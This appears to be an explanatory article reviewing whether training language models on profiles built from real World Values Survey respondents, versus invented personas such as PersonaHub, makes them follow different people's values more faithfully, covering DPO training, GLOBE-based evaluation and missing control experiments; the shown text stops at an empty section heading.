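# Do survey-grounded profiles make trained language models follow people's different values more faithfully?

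## What is a survey-grounded profile, and what would count as an improvement?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from large collections of text. Their developers then train them further on judgements of which replies are better, usually combining many people's judgements into one standard. But people disagree about how to raise children, how far to trust a government and when to put family before work, so advice that suits one user can seem wrong to another. Researchers in *pluralistic alignment* look for ways for these models to serve people whose values differ.

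Much of the work on making language models follow people's different values relies on profiles. A profile is a description of a person (age, country, beliefs, past answers) that a developer either gives to the model along with a question or uses to produce training examples. Recruiting real people to supply thousands of judgements is expensive, so developers often have a language model make the people up. A *survey-grounded profile* starts instead from a real respondent's survey answers. Few experiments directly address whether models trained on such profiles follow real people's values more faithfully.

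### What a pluralistic model is supposed to do

In *Position*, a roadmap for the field, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three ways a model can be pluralistic. Suppose a user asks whether to let their fourteen-year-old son stop going to church. An *Overton-pluralistic* model sets out every reasonable answer: make him go, let him choose, or strike a bargain. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time.) A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a reference population would, so if 60% of that population would make him go, 60% of the model's replies recommend it.

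A *steerably pluralistic* model takes a question and an attribute, which may be a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. Its reply must faithfully reflect the attribute, which means that the reply is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. Pluralistic steerability is the degree to which a model does this when the attribute represents the values of a given person, group or tradition. A model that always lists every reasonable answer can fail completely, since it gives the devout grandmother and the secular father the same list.

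Faithfulness is easier to judge for some attributes than for others. As Sorensen and colleagues point out, an ethical theory may allow only one answer, whereas members of a population disagree with one another. They also warn that a broad attribute can hide differences among the people it describes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, add that a changed reply is little evidence of faithfulness by itself, because a model can respond to a demographic label with a stereotype. These points favour profiles that contain more than a nationality and an age, provided the added detail is true of a real person.

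### Where a profile gets its values

The standard example of an *invented profile* comes from PersonaHub, a collection of a billion short character descriptions that Ge, Chan and colleagues presented in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024). According to *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), they showed language models a text from the web and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. The Decoder reports that they then derived further characters from their relationships to the first ones. A forum post about hives might yield a retired beekeeper, and the beekeeper a honey merchant. The beekeeper is a guess based on a real text, so if a model later attributes views on religion to him, those views are not based on anyone's answers. Such guesses also have their own biases. Ge and colleagues demonstrated the collection on tasks such as writing varied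 maths problems and instructions, where this lack of grounding hardly matters.

A *census-grounded profile* has real demographics. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) sampled demographic traits from individual records in the public files of the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They had GPT-4 discard contradictory combinations, about 8.5% of the total. They then drew a personality from published probabilities for the "Big Five" traits and picked core values and quirks from a list compiled by hand. GPT-4 wrote the remaining, open-ended parts. The resulting 1,586 personas closely match the demographics of the American population, but nothing links a persona's values to the person whose record supplied its age. Official data cannot easily supply that link. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes large existing datasets, including the census,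 as too fragmentary to produce complete, realistic people.

In a survey-grounded profile, the demographics and the values come from the same respondent. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of training examples, takes both from real participants in the Integrated Values Survey (IVS), so if a profile describes a 62-year-old woman, its opinion of obedience is also hers.

Developers can also infer a profile from what a real user does. In *Synthia* (2025), a language model writes each persona from a real user's posts on Bluesky, a social network, excluding replies and reposts. This approach is attractive because no interviewer chose the topics or limited the answers. But the model still has to guess the user's values from whatever they wrote about, and someone who posts only about football has revealed nothing about how much they value obedience. A survey asks everyone the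 same questions, so a profile based on behaviour is not necessarily better grounded than one based on a survey.

### One respondent, from interview to preference pair

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a long-running academic study of what people around the world value. Trained interviewers, usually face to face, question a nationally representative sample in each country, typically of at least 1,200 people. The seventh-wave questionnaire instructs them to read every question exactly as written, without clarifying it, and to explain that there are no right or wrong answers. Most questions are *closed-ended items*, which have fixed answer options. For example, respondents say whether religion is very, rather, not very or not at all important in their life, choose one of five grades of agreement with a statement about the duty to work, and rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. Interviewers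 record "don't know" when a respondent says it, but never offer it as an option. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) describes the released file as a table with a row for each person, a column for each question and a number in every cell.

A sister programme, the European Values Study, covers most of Europe and shares a core of questions with the WVS. The joint file for 2017–2022 holds 156,658 interviews from 92 countries and territories, according to the World Values Survey's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 data-set* (2024). This wider coverage comes with less detail, since the joint file has 231 variables and the WVS file has 606. Agarwal and colleagues call the joint file the IVS, but the two programmes use that name for a longer series of repeated questions. That series includes 452 surveys from 115 countries and territories, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS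 trend 1981-2022*. Readers who want to check a paper's data therefore need to find out which file it used.

A survey respondent might be a 62-year-old Brazilian woman with primary schooling who lives in a mid-sized town. The interviewer hands her a list of eleven qualities that children can learn at home and asks her to choose up to five that she considers especially important. She picks good manners, hard work, a feeling of responsibility, religious faith and obedience. The interviewer codes those five as 1, for "mentioned", and the other six as 2. The survey now records her views on bringing up children as eleven digits: 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1.

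Social scientists interpret the answers in such strings together. The autonomy index that the Institute for Futures Studies describes depends on whether a respondent mentions obedience and religious faith but not independence and determination, which puts this woman at the obedient end. A single 2 is weaker evidence of what she values, because interviewers must not ask yes or no about each quality. She may value tolerance highly but have used up her choices on other qualities. Answers also depend on which qualities are listed. King's College London, in an analysis of parenting priorities, notes that "good manners" was not on the list in the sixth wave.

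Agarwal and colleagues build a profile by combining a respondent's demographics with her answers to one group of related questions. They then prompt a language model to invent a realistic situation in which she might want advice, and to write one reply that agrees with her answers and another that argues the contrary position just as firmly. For this woman, the model might produce a grandmother who asks whether to say something when her fourteen-year-old grandson refuses to go to Mass and her daughter is inclined to let him decide. The preferred reply urges her to speak up for worship and for the respect the boy owes his elders, while the dispreferred reply urges her to trust him to find his own way. A second prompt expands both replies to the length and tone of a chatbot's answer. The question and its two replies form a *preference pair*.

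Only the direction of the preference comes from the survey. The model generated the grandson, the Mass, the daughter and every argument on either side, and the respondent never saw the replies. She gave the interviewer a *stated attitude*, a report of what she values in general. Her *situated preference* is the reply she would favour in a real conversation about a real grandson. The method assumes that her stated attitude predicts her situated preference.

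Castricato and colleagues make a similar assumption for their census-grounded personas. GPT-4 answers a question without seeing the persona, then rewrites the answer to suit the persona, and they assume the persona prefers the rewritten version. A role-playing evaluator agreed with that ranking 96% of the time, but the evaluator was also GPT-4.

### From preference pair to trained model

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses only the preferred reply, which the model learns to reproduce when it receives the question. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both replies. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model. One measures how much likelier the preferred reply has become relative to the reference, subtracts the same quantity for the dispreferred reply, and converts the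 difference into a loss that shrinks as the difference grows:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *x* is the grandmother's question, *y<sub>w</sub>* the preferred reply and *y<sub>l</sub>* the dispreferred one. The two π terms are the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model assign to a reply. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model must move from the reference to lower the loss. With β at 0.1, the value in Agarwal and colleagues' main experiments, the loss for a pair starts at about 0.69, because the two models are identical at first and the bracket is therefore zero. If training brings the bracket to 10, the loss falls to about 0.31. Training lowers the average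 loss over all the pairs.

Developers can do this without retraining the whole model. They can train an *adapter*, a small set of weights added for one purpose, while the base model stays fixed. A common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, which holds about 16.8 million weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 (the rank in the *PLURAL* experiments) adds about 131,000. One base model can have an adapter for Brazil and another for Japan.

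The loss has no variable for the respondent. The model receives her profile only through *x*, which in these experiments contains just the biographical details mentioned in the invented question. Agarwal and colleagues trained each adapter on the pairs of all the sampled respondents from one country, so steering their system means swapping adapters, and the attribute *a* is a country. If the grandmother's neighbour chose independence and imagination, her pairs would train the Brazilian adapter in the opposite direction, and where the two women's questions look alike, the model could only learn a compromise between them. To steer by person, a developer has to put the profile itself into the input or train an adapter for every user.

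### What "grounding helps" can mean

A model meets a *population target* if it matches a group's average, and an *individual target* if it matches a particular person. Agarwal and colleagues use a population target when they score an adapted model's replies on nine cultural dimensions and compare the averages with a country's published scores. They also had evaluators judge separately which of two replies was more typical of their country and which was closer to their own values. One Japanese evaluator explained that Japanese society prizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Agarwal and colleagues published only the judgements about countries, saying the sample was too small for personal values to reveal a national tendency.

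Neither target directly measures steering. Measuring it requires replacing one person's profile with another's and checking whether the replies move in the right direction and by the right amount. Suppose the grandmother and her neighbour each want advice that falls at a particular point on a scale from 0 (let children decide) to 10 (insist on obedience), and two models answer them as follows.

| | Grandmother | Neighbour | Average | Gap |
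|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each woman wants | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Model A | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Model B | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |

Model A matches the population target exactly but barely distinguishes between the two women. Model B misses the average by two points but reproduces the full gap between them. The models tie on the individual target because each is two points off for each woman. A study that reported only one of these results would not reveal the others, and a developer who relied on it could easily choose the wrong model.

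A model can also reverse the difference between groups, which is worse than narrowing it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size whose members choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that swaps the two. It correctly predicts 0.5 for the whole population but is wrong by 0.6 about each group. They also argue that accuracy about particular users does not establish that a system covers a population. Sorensen and colleagues object to averages even as a measure of populations and would compare whole distributions of answers. A country where people answer either 8 or 3 can have the same average as one where everyone answers near the middle.

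An improvement on any of these measures could have causes other than the survey answers. A model trained on thousands of survey-grounded pairs has also been trained on more advice about family and religion, for example, and more replies that take sides, than a model without this training. To attribute an improvement to the survey answers, researchers have to keep the base model, the number of pairs and the writing procedure the same, and change only the source of the profiles.

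## What goes wrong when a language model invents the profiles?

A language model that writes a profile has to guess whatever the prompt leaves out. A wrong guess about one imaginary person does little harm, but a model tends to make similar guesses each time, so it can repeat the error across the million profiles a developer may ask for. Researchers usually look for such errors by having a model answer questions in character and comparing its answers with real people's. They have found that a simulated population's opinions can shift in one direction as models write more of each profile, and that these opinions fit together more neatly than real people's do.

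### How far the simulated public drifts

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* measures the drift by varying how much of each profile a model writes. The simplest profiles, "meta personas", contain only demographic traits sampled from census data. A model adds more factual details to make "objective tabular" personas, and beliefs and personality to make "subjective tabular" ones. "Descriptive" personas are free-form portraits. One profile describes a 27-year-old man of Chinese descent in New York who is a liberal, an atheist and a Democrat, scores 4.2 for openness and taps his feet when he concentrates. Each guess is believable, but his age and ancestry don't determine his politics, and a model that always makes the most likely guess will leave out the people like him who vote Republican.

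Language models then answered as these people in simulated US presidential elections and opinion surveys. As models wrote more of each profile, the results moved further from the real ones and the simulated electorate shifted to the left. With descriptive personas, the Democratic candidate carried every state in the simulated 2024 election, including the 31 that Donald Trump actually carried.

The profiles also became more cheerful as they grew. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* reports a similar bias, with an average positivity score of 5.99 for model-written content and 5.60 for real people's. The cheerfulness may partly explain the drift, since a profile without debt, illness or resentment is missing some of the reasons people vote as they do.

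Extra detail can also make a simulation more accurate. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE each answered a questionnaire as about 8,000 imaginary Koreans. Their demographics followed official statistics, and another language model had written their life stories. Kim and Cho compared the answers with a national survey of media habits, such as whether people had used generative AI or watched short videos. When they gave the models only a person's sex and age, the average error for each sex-and-age group was 22.3 percentage points for Gemini and 22.1 for K-EXAONE. With the full profile, it fell to 18.3 and 15.1. Kim and Cho credit the life stories, but the full profiles also included occupation, education and province, which could account for some of the gain. They also cite a benchmark based on a survey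 in Seoul in which life stories made the fit worse.

Even the full profiles were less accurate than simply predicting the national average for every group, regardless of sex and age. That would have been off by only 11.6 points, so the differences that the models introduced between groups made their predictions worse. Gemini, for example, exaggerated the link between youth and technology so much that it underestimated video streaming among people in their sixties by 64 points.

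The profiles caused only part of this error. Kim and Cho took a sample of the same imaginary people and reworded one question about short videos to name services such as TikTok. The share whom Gemini described as viewers rose from 31.6% to 76.8%. A wrong answer in a simulation can come from the profile, the question or the model that plays the part, and few experiments separate the three.

### Opinions that fit together too well

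A simulated public can have the right average opinion even if the individuals in it don't resemble real people. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most citizens' opinions are only loosely connected to one another. Someone may want both stricter climate policy and lower taxes without feeling any tension between them, and ideological consistency is mostly found among people who follow politics closely. Language models tend to produce people whose opinions all fit a single ideology.

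Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents from three American surveys, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones. The simulated answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the real answers. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Simulated members of the same party also differed less from one another than real members did.

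GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, produced the largest distortions, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves. But it answered all of a person's questions together, while the two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, answered them separately. Some of its consistency may come from having its earlier answers in context.

Developers can try to loosen these packages by asking for more diverse people, adding life stories or raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. To see whether this works, Bang and colleagues calculated how consistently a simulated person answers the same question twice:

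$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance within each person}}$$

Reliability is 1 if people differ from one another but each always gives the same answer, and 0 if everyone answers at random from the same distribution. Randomness in each person's answers also weakens correlations. Suppose that two opinions would correlate at 0.5 if everyone answered consistently, and that each question has a reliability of 0.6. With independent noise, the observed correlation falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the correlation among real people is also 0.3, the simulation looks accurate, even though the underlying opinions still correlate at 0.5.

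The usual remedies brought Qwen's correlations closer to the human level, but they also made its answers less reliable. Reliability fell to between 33% and 59% of that of real respondents, whom the original researchers had questioned again after ten days. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases, and simulated ones in 14.9% to 18.1%. For example, model-written life stories brought correlations between unrelated issues almost exactly to the human level (1.02 times), but the figure rose to 1.65 when Bang and colleagues adjusted the same simulated people to answer as consistently as real ones. Gemma's answers mostly stayed stable under these remedies, but most of its correlations remained about 1.7 to 2 times the human level.

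Bang and colleagues made considerable progress without using any individual's survey answers in the profiles, although real answers would seem to be the obvious solution because they include whatever odd combinations of views a person holds. They gave each simulated person a level of political interest, a set of value priorities and some departures from the party line, all drawn at random, with more departures for people who paid less attention to politics. They then made each person's answers more consistent and adjusted the overall results to match published survey totals. On Qwen, in the survey they used for development, this brought reliability to 95% of the human level and correlations between unrelated issues to 1.10 times the human level. Adding random hobbies and routines instead worked much less well, so the improvement did not come simply from longer profiles.

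The simulated public still differed more from a human sample than two human samples differ from each other. All three surveys were also American and political, and Bang and colleagues do not claim to reproduce particular individuals. Nevertheless, their result weakens the case that only real answers can produce realistic disagreement. It also suggests a limit on survey-grounded profiles, because the random departures did not carry over to subjects the profile did not mention. A model that knows only a respondent's views on raising children may therefore make her other opinions more consistent than they are.

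### What real demographics can and cannot repair

Developers who want more realistic profiles often begin with the census, though many studies don't discuss whether their profiles are representative at all. *Whose Personae?*, a review of 63 studies published between 2023 and 2025, found that only 35% did. Census data can make the proportions of age groups, graduates and veterans match the population, but it doesn't show what any of these people value.

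In PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues filled that gap with some traits drawn separately and others written by GPT-4. For the traits GPT-4 wrote, they divided a person's life into broad categories, such as lifestyle and personality, and selected several for each profile to ensure variety. Traits written by GPT-4 may fit together too neatly, while those drawn separately may hardly fit together at all. When Bang and colleagues drew each answer separately from the answers of the person's party, without using a language model, correlations between unrelated issues fell to about half the human level.

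Castricato and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of people. Eighty participants each imitated one of 20 personas and chose between answers on its behalf. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4's choices and theirs was mostly 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that GPT-4 and human readers understand a description in the same way. But the participants were imitating personas too, so their agreement with GPT-4 is no evidence that a real person with the same age, job and schooling would hold the values in the description.

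In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can predict people's values from real demographics. They gave two models eight traits, including religion, income and ethnicity, for each of more than 2,300 American respondents to the World Values Survey, and asked the models to predict each person's answers to 31 questions. They then asked the same questions without the traits.

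| Model | Correct without traits | Correct with traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would have scored 27.3%. The traits made almost no difference overall, and the largest changes tended to be in small groups, where estimates are least certain. Both models are small and Llama-2 dates from 2023, so stronger models might make better use of the same information. However, the much newer models in Kim and Cho's study also produced inaccurate differences between groups when given accurate demographics. A developer who wants a profile to contain a real person's values will probably have to ask that person about them.

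### Does a biased simulation mean worse training?

These studies show that invented profiles distort simulated opinion, but they do not test the effect of training a model on them. A simulation needs the right number of devout grandmothers, for example, but a model trained to adapt to its user might learn to answer them just as well from a collection that contains far too many or too few.

The argument is easier to see in the quantity that training minimises. If *q(a)* is the share of profiles of kind *a*, and *L<sub>a</sub>* is the average loss on their examples, the total is

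$$L(\theta) = \sum_a q(a)\,L_a(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. If the model receives the profile as part of its input and is flexible enough to learn every kind of person, it can minimise each *L<sub>a</sub>* separately. The shares then make little difference, provided that every kind appears often enough. An invented collection could even be better than a representative one, because a developer can add as many rare people as the model needs to learn from.

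Castricato and colleagues took their questions from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models, but matched the questions with personas at random. In real data, certain groups ask about certain subjects more than others do, so a model could learn to guess the user's group from the subject and repeat that group's usual opinion without using the profile. They deliberately accepted less realistic data to prevent this.

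The defence of invented profiles works only if the profile is in the model's input. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, the input had no profile, because each country had one adapter for everyone. In such a system, an unrepresentative set of profiles leads directly to wrong answers. If a model had invented the Brazilian profiles and nine in ten favoured independence over obedience, the adapter would have learned to favour independence, whatever Brazilians think.

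Making the personas more varied also doesn't correct mistaken preferences. In PERSONA, GPT-4 decides which reply suits each persona, so if it misjudges what religious people want, adding religious personas gives the trained model more examples of the same mistake. The risk is greater when GPT-4 has to infer a preference from someone's age or nationality than when the profile states the relevant value. If a profile says a woman prizes obedience, a reply that respects obedience suits her even if she is invented.

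When the profile is in the input, excessive consistency seems likely to do more damage in training than the leftward drift, although the drift looks more dramatic in a simulated election. Excessive consistency reduces the variety of profiles, while a collection with too many Democrats can still contain Democrats of every kind. Suppose that every religious person in a collection also wants lower taxes. The data then doesn't show whether religion or economic opinion should guide advice about a tax proposal, so a model trained on it may give the wrong advice to a religious user who wants higher taxes.

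Real survey answers would supply some of the missing combinations, but a model may not learn them. Bang and colleagues cite Williams and colleagues (2026), who found that neither prompting with personas nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. If a developer can create enough variety by drawing traits at random, real answers might help only because they are varied, and a cheaper source of variety would work as well. Only a matched training comparison, tested on real people, can show whether real answers help because of the combinations they contain or only because of their variety.

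## Does training on real survey answers beat training on invented personas?

Agarwal and colleagues came close to a matched training comparison in an appendix to *PLURAL*, published in July 2026. Training on pairs based on survey answers brought a model closer to India's published cultural profile than training on the same number of pairs based on PersonaHub characters. But the two sets of pairs differed in several ways besides whether the people were real, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the survey answers.

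### From survey file to training data

Agarwal and colleagues used the survey's documentation to regroup the items that interviewers had asked together, which gave them 59 groups. They wanted only the groups about what the psychologist Milton Rokeach called prescriptive beliefs, which are beliefs about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. This rule excludes questions about whether elections are fair, which are about what the world is like, and questions about how often someone attends religious services, which are about a personal practice.

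Two of the researchers sorted the groups independently and agreed on 79.7% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65). They kept the 35 groups that either of them had called prescriptive, then added six more after a second look, for a total of 41.

They next drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They chose that sample size because, in 99% of simulated draws, no more than 5% of respondents would have to change category to match the country exactly. The samples are therefore representative on those three traits, but their opinions can still differ noticeably from the country's. For example, a view that half of Indians hold could plausibly be held by only 40 of the 100 Indian respondents, or by 60.

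For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model wrote five situations, each with a pair of replies, and then expanded the replies. Agarwal and colleagues picked the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. In one situation, written for a Brazilian woman in her fifties, she asks whether to join an unofficial strike that her coworkers are planning after two accidents in a month at their factory. The preferred reply tells her to report the danger through official channels and keep her job, and the dispreferred one tells her that management can't fire everyone.

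Each country has up to 20,500 pairs (100 respondents × 41 groups × 5 situations). India had 18,096 for training after Agarwal and colleagues removed overlong prompts and set some pairs aside for validation. All the pairs are in English, so that differences in language would not be mistaken for differences in values.

The conversion seems to have preserved much of what the survey recorded. The researchers read 50 random pairs and judged that 98% followed the respondent's answers, although one Japanese scenario involved a cannabis shop, which would be illegal there. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time with the original answers and 78.0% with the generated replies, compared with 20% by chance.

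Finally, they used DPO to train an adapter for each of the five countries on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with a single pass through the data.

### How a model gets a score for India

Agarwal and colleagues tested the adapters using GLOBE rather than survey questions. GLOBE is a study of culture and leadership, published in 2004, that covers more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. It describes each society by its position on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness, future orientation and gender egalitarianism.

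Elise Karinshak and colleagues turned this framework into a benchmark for language models in 2024. It has 900 open-ended dilemmas, 100 for each dimension. A performance orientation dilemma might be about whether employees should get equal or merit-based bonuses. Another language model, here GPT-5 Mini, reads each reply and scores it from 1 to 7. On performance orientation, a high score means the reply favours results and individual achievement, and a low score means it favours belonging and harmony.

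The final measure is the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\left|\hat{\mu}_d - \mu_d\right|$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_d$ is the model's average score over the 100 dilemmas on dimension *d*, and $\mu_d$ is the country's published score. If a country scores 4 on a dimension, a model has no error on it whether all its replies score 4 or 50 score 1 and 50 score 7. The measure targets a population, so it takes no account of any particular person.

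The adapters never saw GLOBE's dilemmas, so a better score can't come from memorising survey items. GPT-5 Mini's scores agreed closely with those of two stronger models on 500 replies, but Agarwal and colleagues did not compare them with human scores. They relied instead on Karinshak's earlier validation of the same prompt.

On this measure, training on the full survey data reduced the error in all five countries, from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Telling the model only the user's country reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant.

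### The comparison with PersonaHub

The survey-based pairs produced these gains, but pairs about invented Indians might have done the same. To check, Agarwal and colleagues searched PersonaHub for characters whose descriptions contained the string "india". They found about 1,300 and used the same three models and two writing stages to produce about 5,500 pairs from them. They then trained one adapter on 5,000 of these pairs and another on 5,000 pairs drawn at random from the Indian survey data.

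| Training data | Mean absolute error | Reduction in points | Reduction in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – | – |
| PersonaHub, 5,000 pairs | 1.213 | 0.091 | 7 |
| Survey answers, 5,000 pairs | 1.069 | 0.235 | 18 |
| Survey answers, all Indian pairs | 0.943 | 0.361 | 28 |

With the same base model, number of pairs and writing procedure, training on survey answers reduced the error about 2.6 times as much as training on PersonaHub characters did. This is the best evidence so far that grounding helps in training.

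The two adapters differ by 0.144 points on a 1-to-7 scale, or 2.4% of its range. Changing about three replies in every hundred from a 2 to a 7 would close that gap. It's hard to say whether a user would notice, because the average doesn't show whether many replies shifted slightly or a few reversed.

The remaining error is much larger than the difference between the adapters. The published profiles of the five countries in the study differ by only 0.494 points on average, so a model that reproduced the profile of Brazil or Japan would probably have come closer to India than any of the trained models did. Most of the error therefore can't be specific to India. For example, the judge's scores may not correspond to the managers' questionnaire, or Llama may lean too far in one direction for every country.

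Training that corrects a shared error of this kind lowers the score for India without teaching the model anything specific to India. Agarwal and colleagues tried to avoid a similar problem when they tested other base models. They chose Brazil over India because India is closer to the global average, so a model can improve on India just by becoming more average. But they ran the PersonaHub comparison on India. They also found that the five adapters ended up much more alike than the five countries are, which makes a shared correction even more plausible.

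The paper also gives no measure of uncertainty for this comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, a 15.7% reduction for Japan was significant, but none of the reductions from naming the country, which were at most 6.3%, were. By that rough guide, the survey adapter's 18% would probably be significant and PersonaHub's 7% might not be. The difference between them, 11 percentage points, falls between 6.3 and 15.7, where the paper gives no guidance. Even a significant result would not show how much the score changes after retraining with a different random seed or a different draw of 5,000 pairs.

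The choice of base model matters too. On two Qwen models, training on the full survey data for Brazil reduced the error by 6.7% and 6.0%, slightly less than training on invented personas did for India on Llama. Agarwal and colleagues had not tuned the training settings for Qwen, so tuning might improve its results. Nobody has trained Qwen on the PersonaHub pairs, so the evidence that survey answers work better comes from only one country and one small model.

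### What else the survey supplied

The two sets of pairs were written from different amounts of information about each person, although Agarwal and colleagues describe them as "differing only in the source of grounding". A survey respondent's profile includes demographics, a set of questions about values and the respondent's answers, whereas a PersonaHub character is often little more than an occupation and an interest.

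The survey adapter may have done better partly because it was trained on more relevant questions, and this effect could be large. If an invented persona is a street-food chef in Mumbai, five situations in which he wants advice might well concern suppliers and menus. The survey's 41 groups of questions steer the writer towards family, work and authority, which are much the same topics as in GLOBE's dilemmas. Agarwal and colleagues print the prompt for the survey-based pairs but not the one for PersonaHub, so readers can't check how firmly it required conflicts of values.

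The survey also supplied a representative mix of people. PersonaHub's Indian personas may not match India's population in age or education, and an adapter that serves a whole country learns from whatever mix it gets. The mismatch might have helped PersonaHub, since a collection full of professionals could resemble GLOBE's middle managers more than a cross-section of the public does. If so, the survey adapter did better even though its respondents were less like those managers.

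The survey data's advantage is unlikely to come from a greater variety of people. Its 5,000 pairs came from at most 100 respondents, or about 50 pairs each, whereas the 5,000 PersonaHub pairs came from at least 1,000 characters. The survey data did, however, probably cover a wider range of value questions.

A search for "india" that ignores capital letters also finds Indiana, Indianapolis, American Indians and a London cook who makes Indian food. If the PersonaHub profiles counted as Indian included people from Indiana, the invented pairs would have taught the model some Midwestern values, and the comparison would have made invented profiles look worse than they are. Agarwal and colleagues do not describe any check for such matches. There may be only a handful, and anyone with the 1,300 descriptions could count them in an afternoon.

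Finding only 1,300 characters connected to India in a collection of a billion would be odd, since that is fewer than one in 700,000. The researchers probably searched a much smaller release. *Polypersona* (2025), a dataset for simulating survey answers, likewise started from 200,000 PersonaHub characters. Agarwal and colleagues treat the shortage of Indian characters as a sign that surveys have an advantage in scale, but a developer who needs more can generate them with a language model.

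Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided both the shortage and the false matches in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*. They took one-line PersonaHub characters, assigned them to the country they wanted and had a model expand them into full profiles. They used these profiles only to prompt models in simulated surveys. If *PLURAL* had used the same method for training, it would have had a cleaner set of invented Indian personas, large enough to compare with all 18,096 survey pairs.

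### The control that nobody has run

To isolate the effect of the answers, researchers would have to keep the Indian respondents, their demographics and the questions the same, and change only the answers attributed to each respondent. They could do this in several ways, which would test different explanations.

| Answers used for the Indian pairs | Where they come from | What a tie with the real answers would suggest |
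|---|---|---|
| Guessed | A language model predicts them from each respondent's demographics | The model already knew enough about Indian values |
| Foreign | Respondents in a very different country | The topics and the format produced the gain |
| Shuffled | Other Indian respondents | India's overall mix of answers is enough |

Guessed answers are the most useful comparison for a developer, because they cost almost nothing and need only the published questionnaire. Agarwal and colleagues mention an earlier method, CulturePark, in which models answer World Values Survey questions, and they object that such answers can be incomplete or stereotyped. Their concern is reasonable, since Taday Morocho and colleagues found that demographics barely helped two small models predict Americans' survey answers. But *PLURAL* doesn't include a model trained on guessed answers, and guesses that are wrong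 about most individuals can still be roughly right about a country's average, which is all that GLOBE measures.

To control for the shared error, researchers could replace the Indian respondents' answers with those of Swedes and train the adapter as before. If its error for India also fell from 1.304 to about 1.07, Indian values could not explain the drop. If the error fell only to about 1.2, real Indian answers would account for most of the survey's advantage over PersonaHub.

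Shuffling answers among Indians sounds like the most natural control, but in *PLURAL* it would probably change very little. All the Indian pairs train a single adapter. If *a<sub>i,g</sub>* stands for respondent *i*'s answers to question group *g*, the training loss is roughly

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_g \ell(\theta;\, g,\, a_{i,g})$$

where ℓ is the loss on the pairs that those answers produce. If two respondents exchange their answers, the terms of the sum change places and the total stays the same. The formula is only approximate, because the invented questions often mention the respondent's age or town, so an exchange would attach some opinions to unlikely people. But a GLOBE score can hardly detect that.

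Shuffling answers between respondents is informative when the model receives a person's profile and has to satisfy that person. If a 62-year-old grandmother who prizes obedience swaps answers with a neighbour who prizes independence, a model trained on the swapped answers will learn to give each of them the other's advice. If people's own answers matter, the model would then perform much worse in a test on real individuals. *PLURAL*'s comparison can't show whether knowing a particular respondent's answers helps, because neither its adapters nor its measure distinguishes one Indian respondent from another.

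In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained models on real respondents' answers to 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others. A profile of about 60 words summarised each respondent's demographics and values. The best model, Tulu 3 with 70 billion parameters, gave the respondent's exact answer 57.9% of the time, 8.2 percentage points more than before training.

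The model had read a description of each person's values, but it still did worse than a rule that used only the person's country. Choosing the most common answer in the respondent's country is right 63.2% of the time, although this figure is somewhat inflated because Ziaei calculated it from the test answers themselves. Choosing the most common overall answer to each question is right 52.6% of the time. For GLOBE, the equivalent baseline would be the error of a model that scores 4 on every dimension, or that matches the average of all 62 societies, but Agarwal and colleagues report neither.

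### GRAVITY and the readers of book reviews

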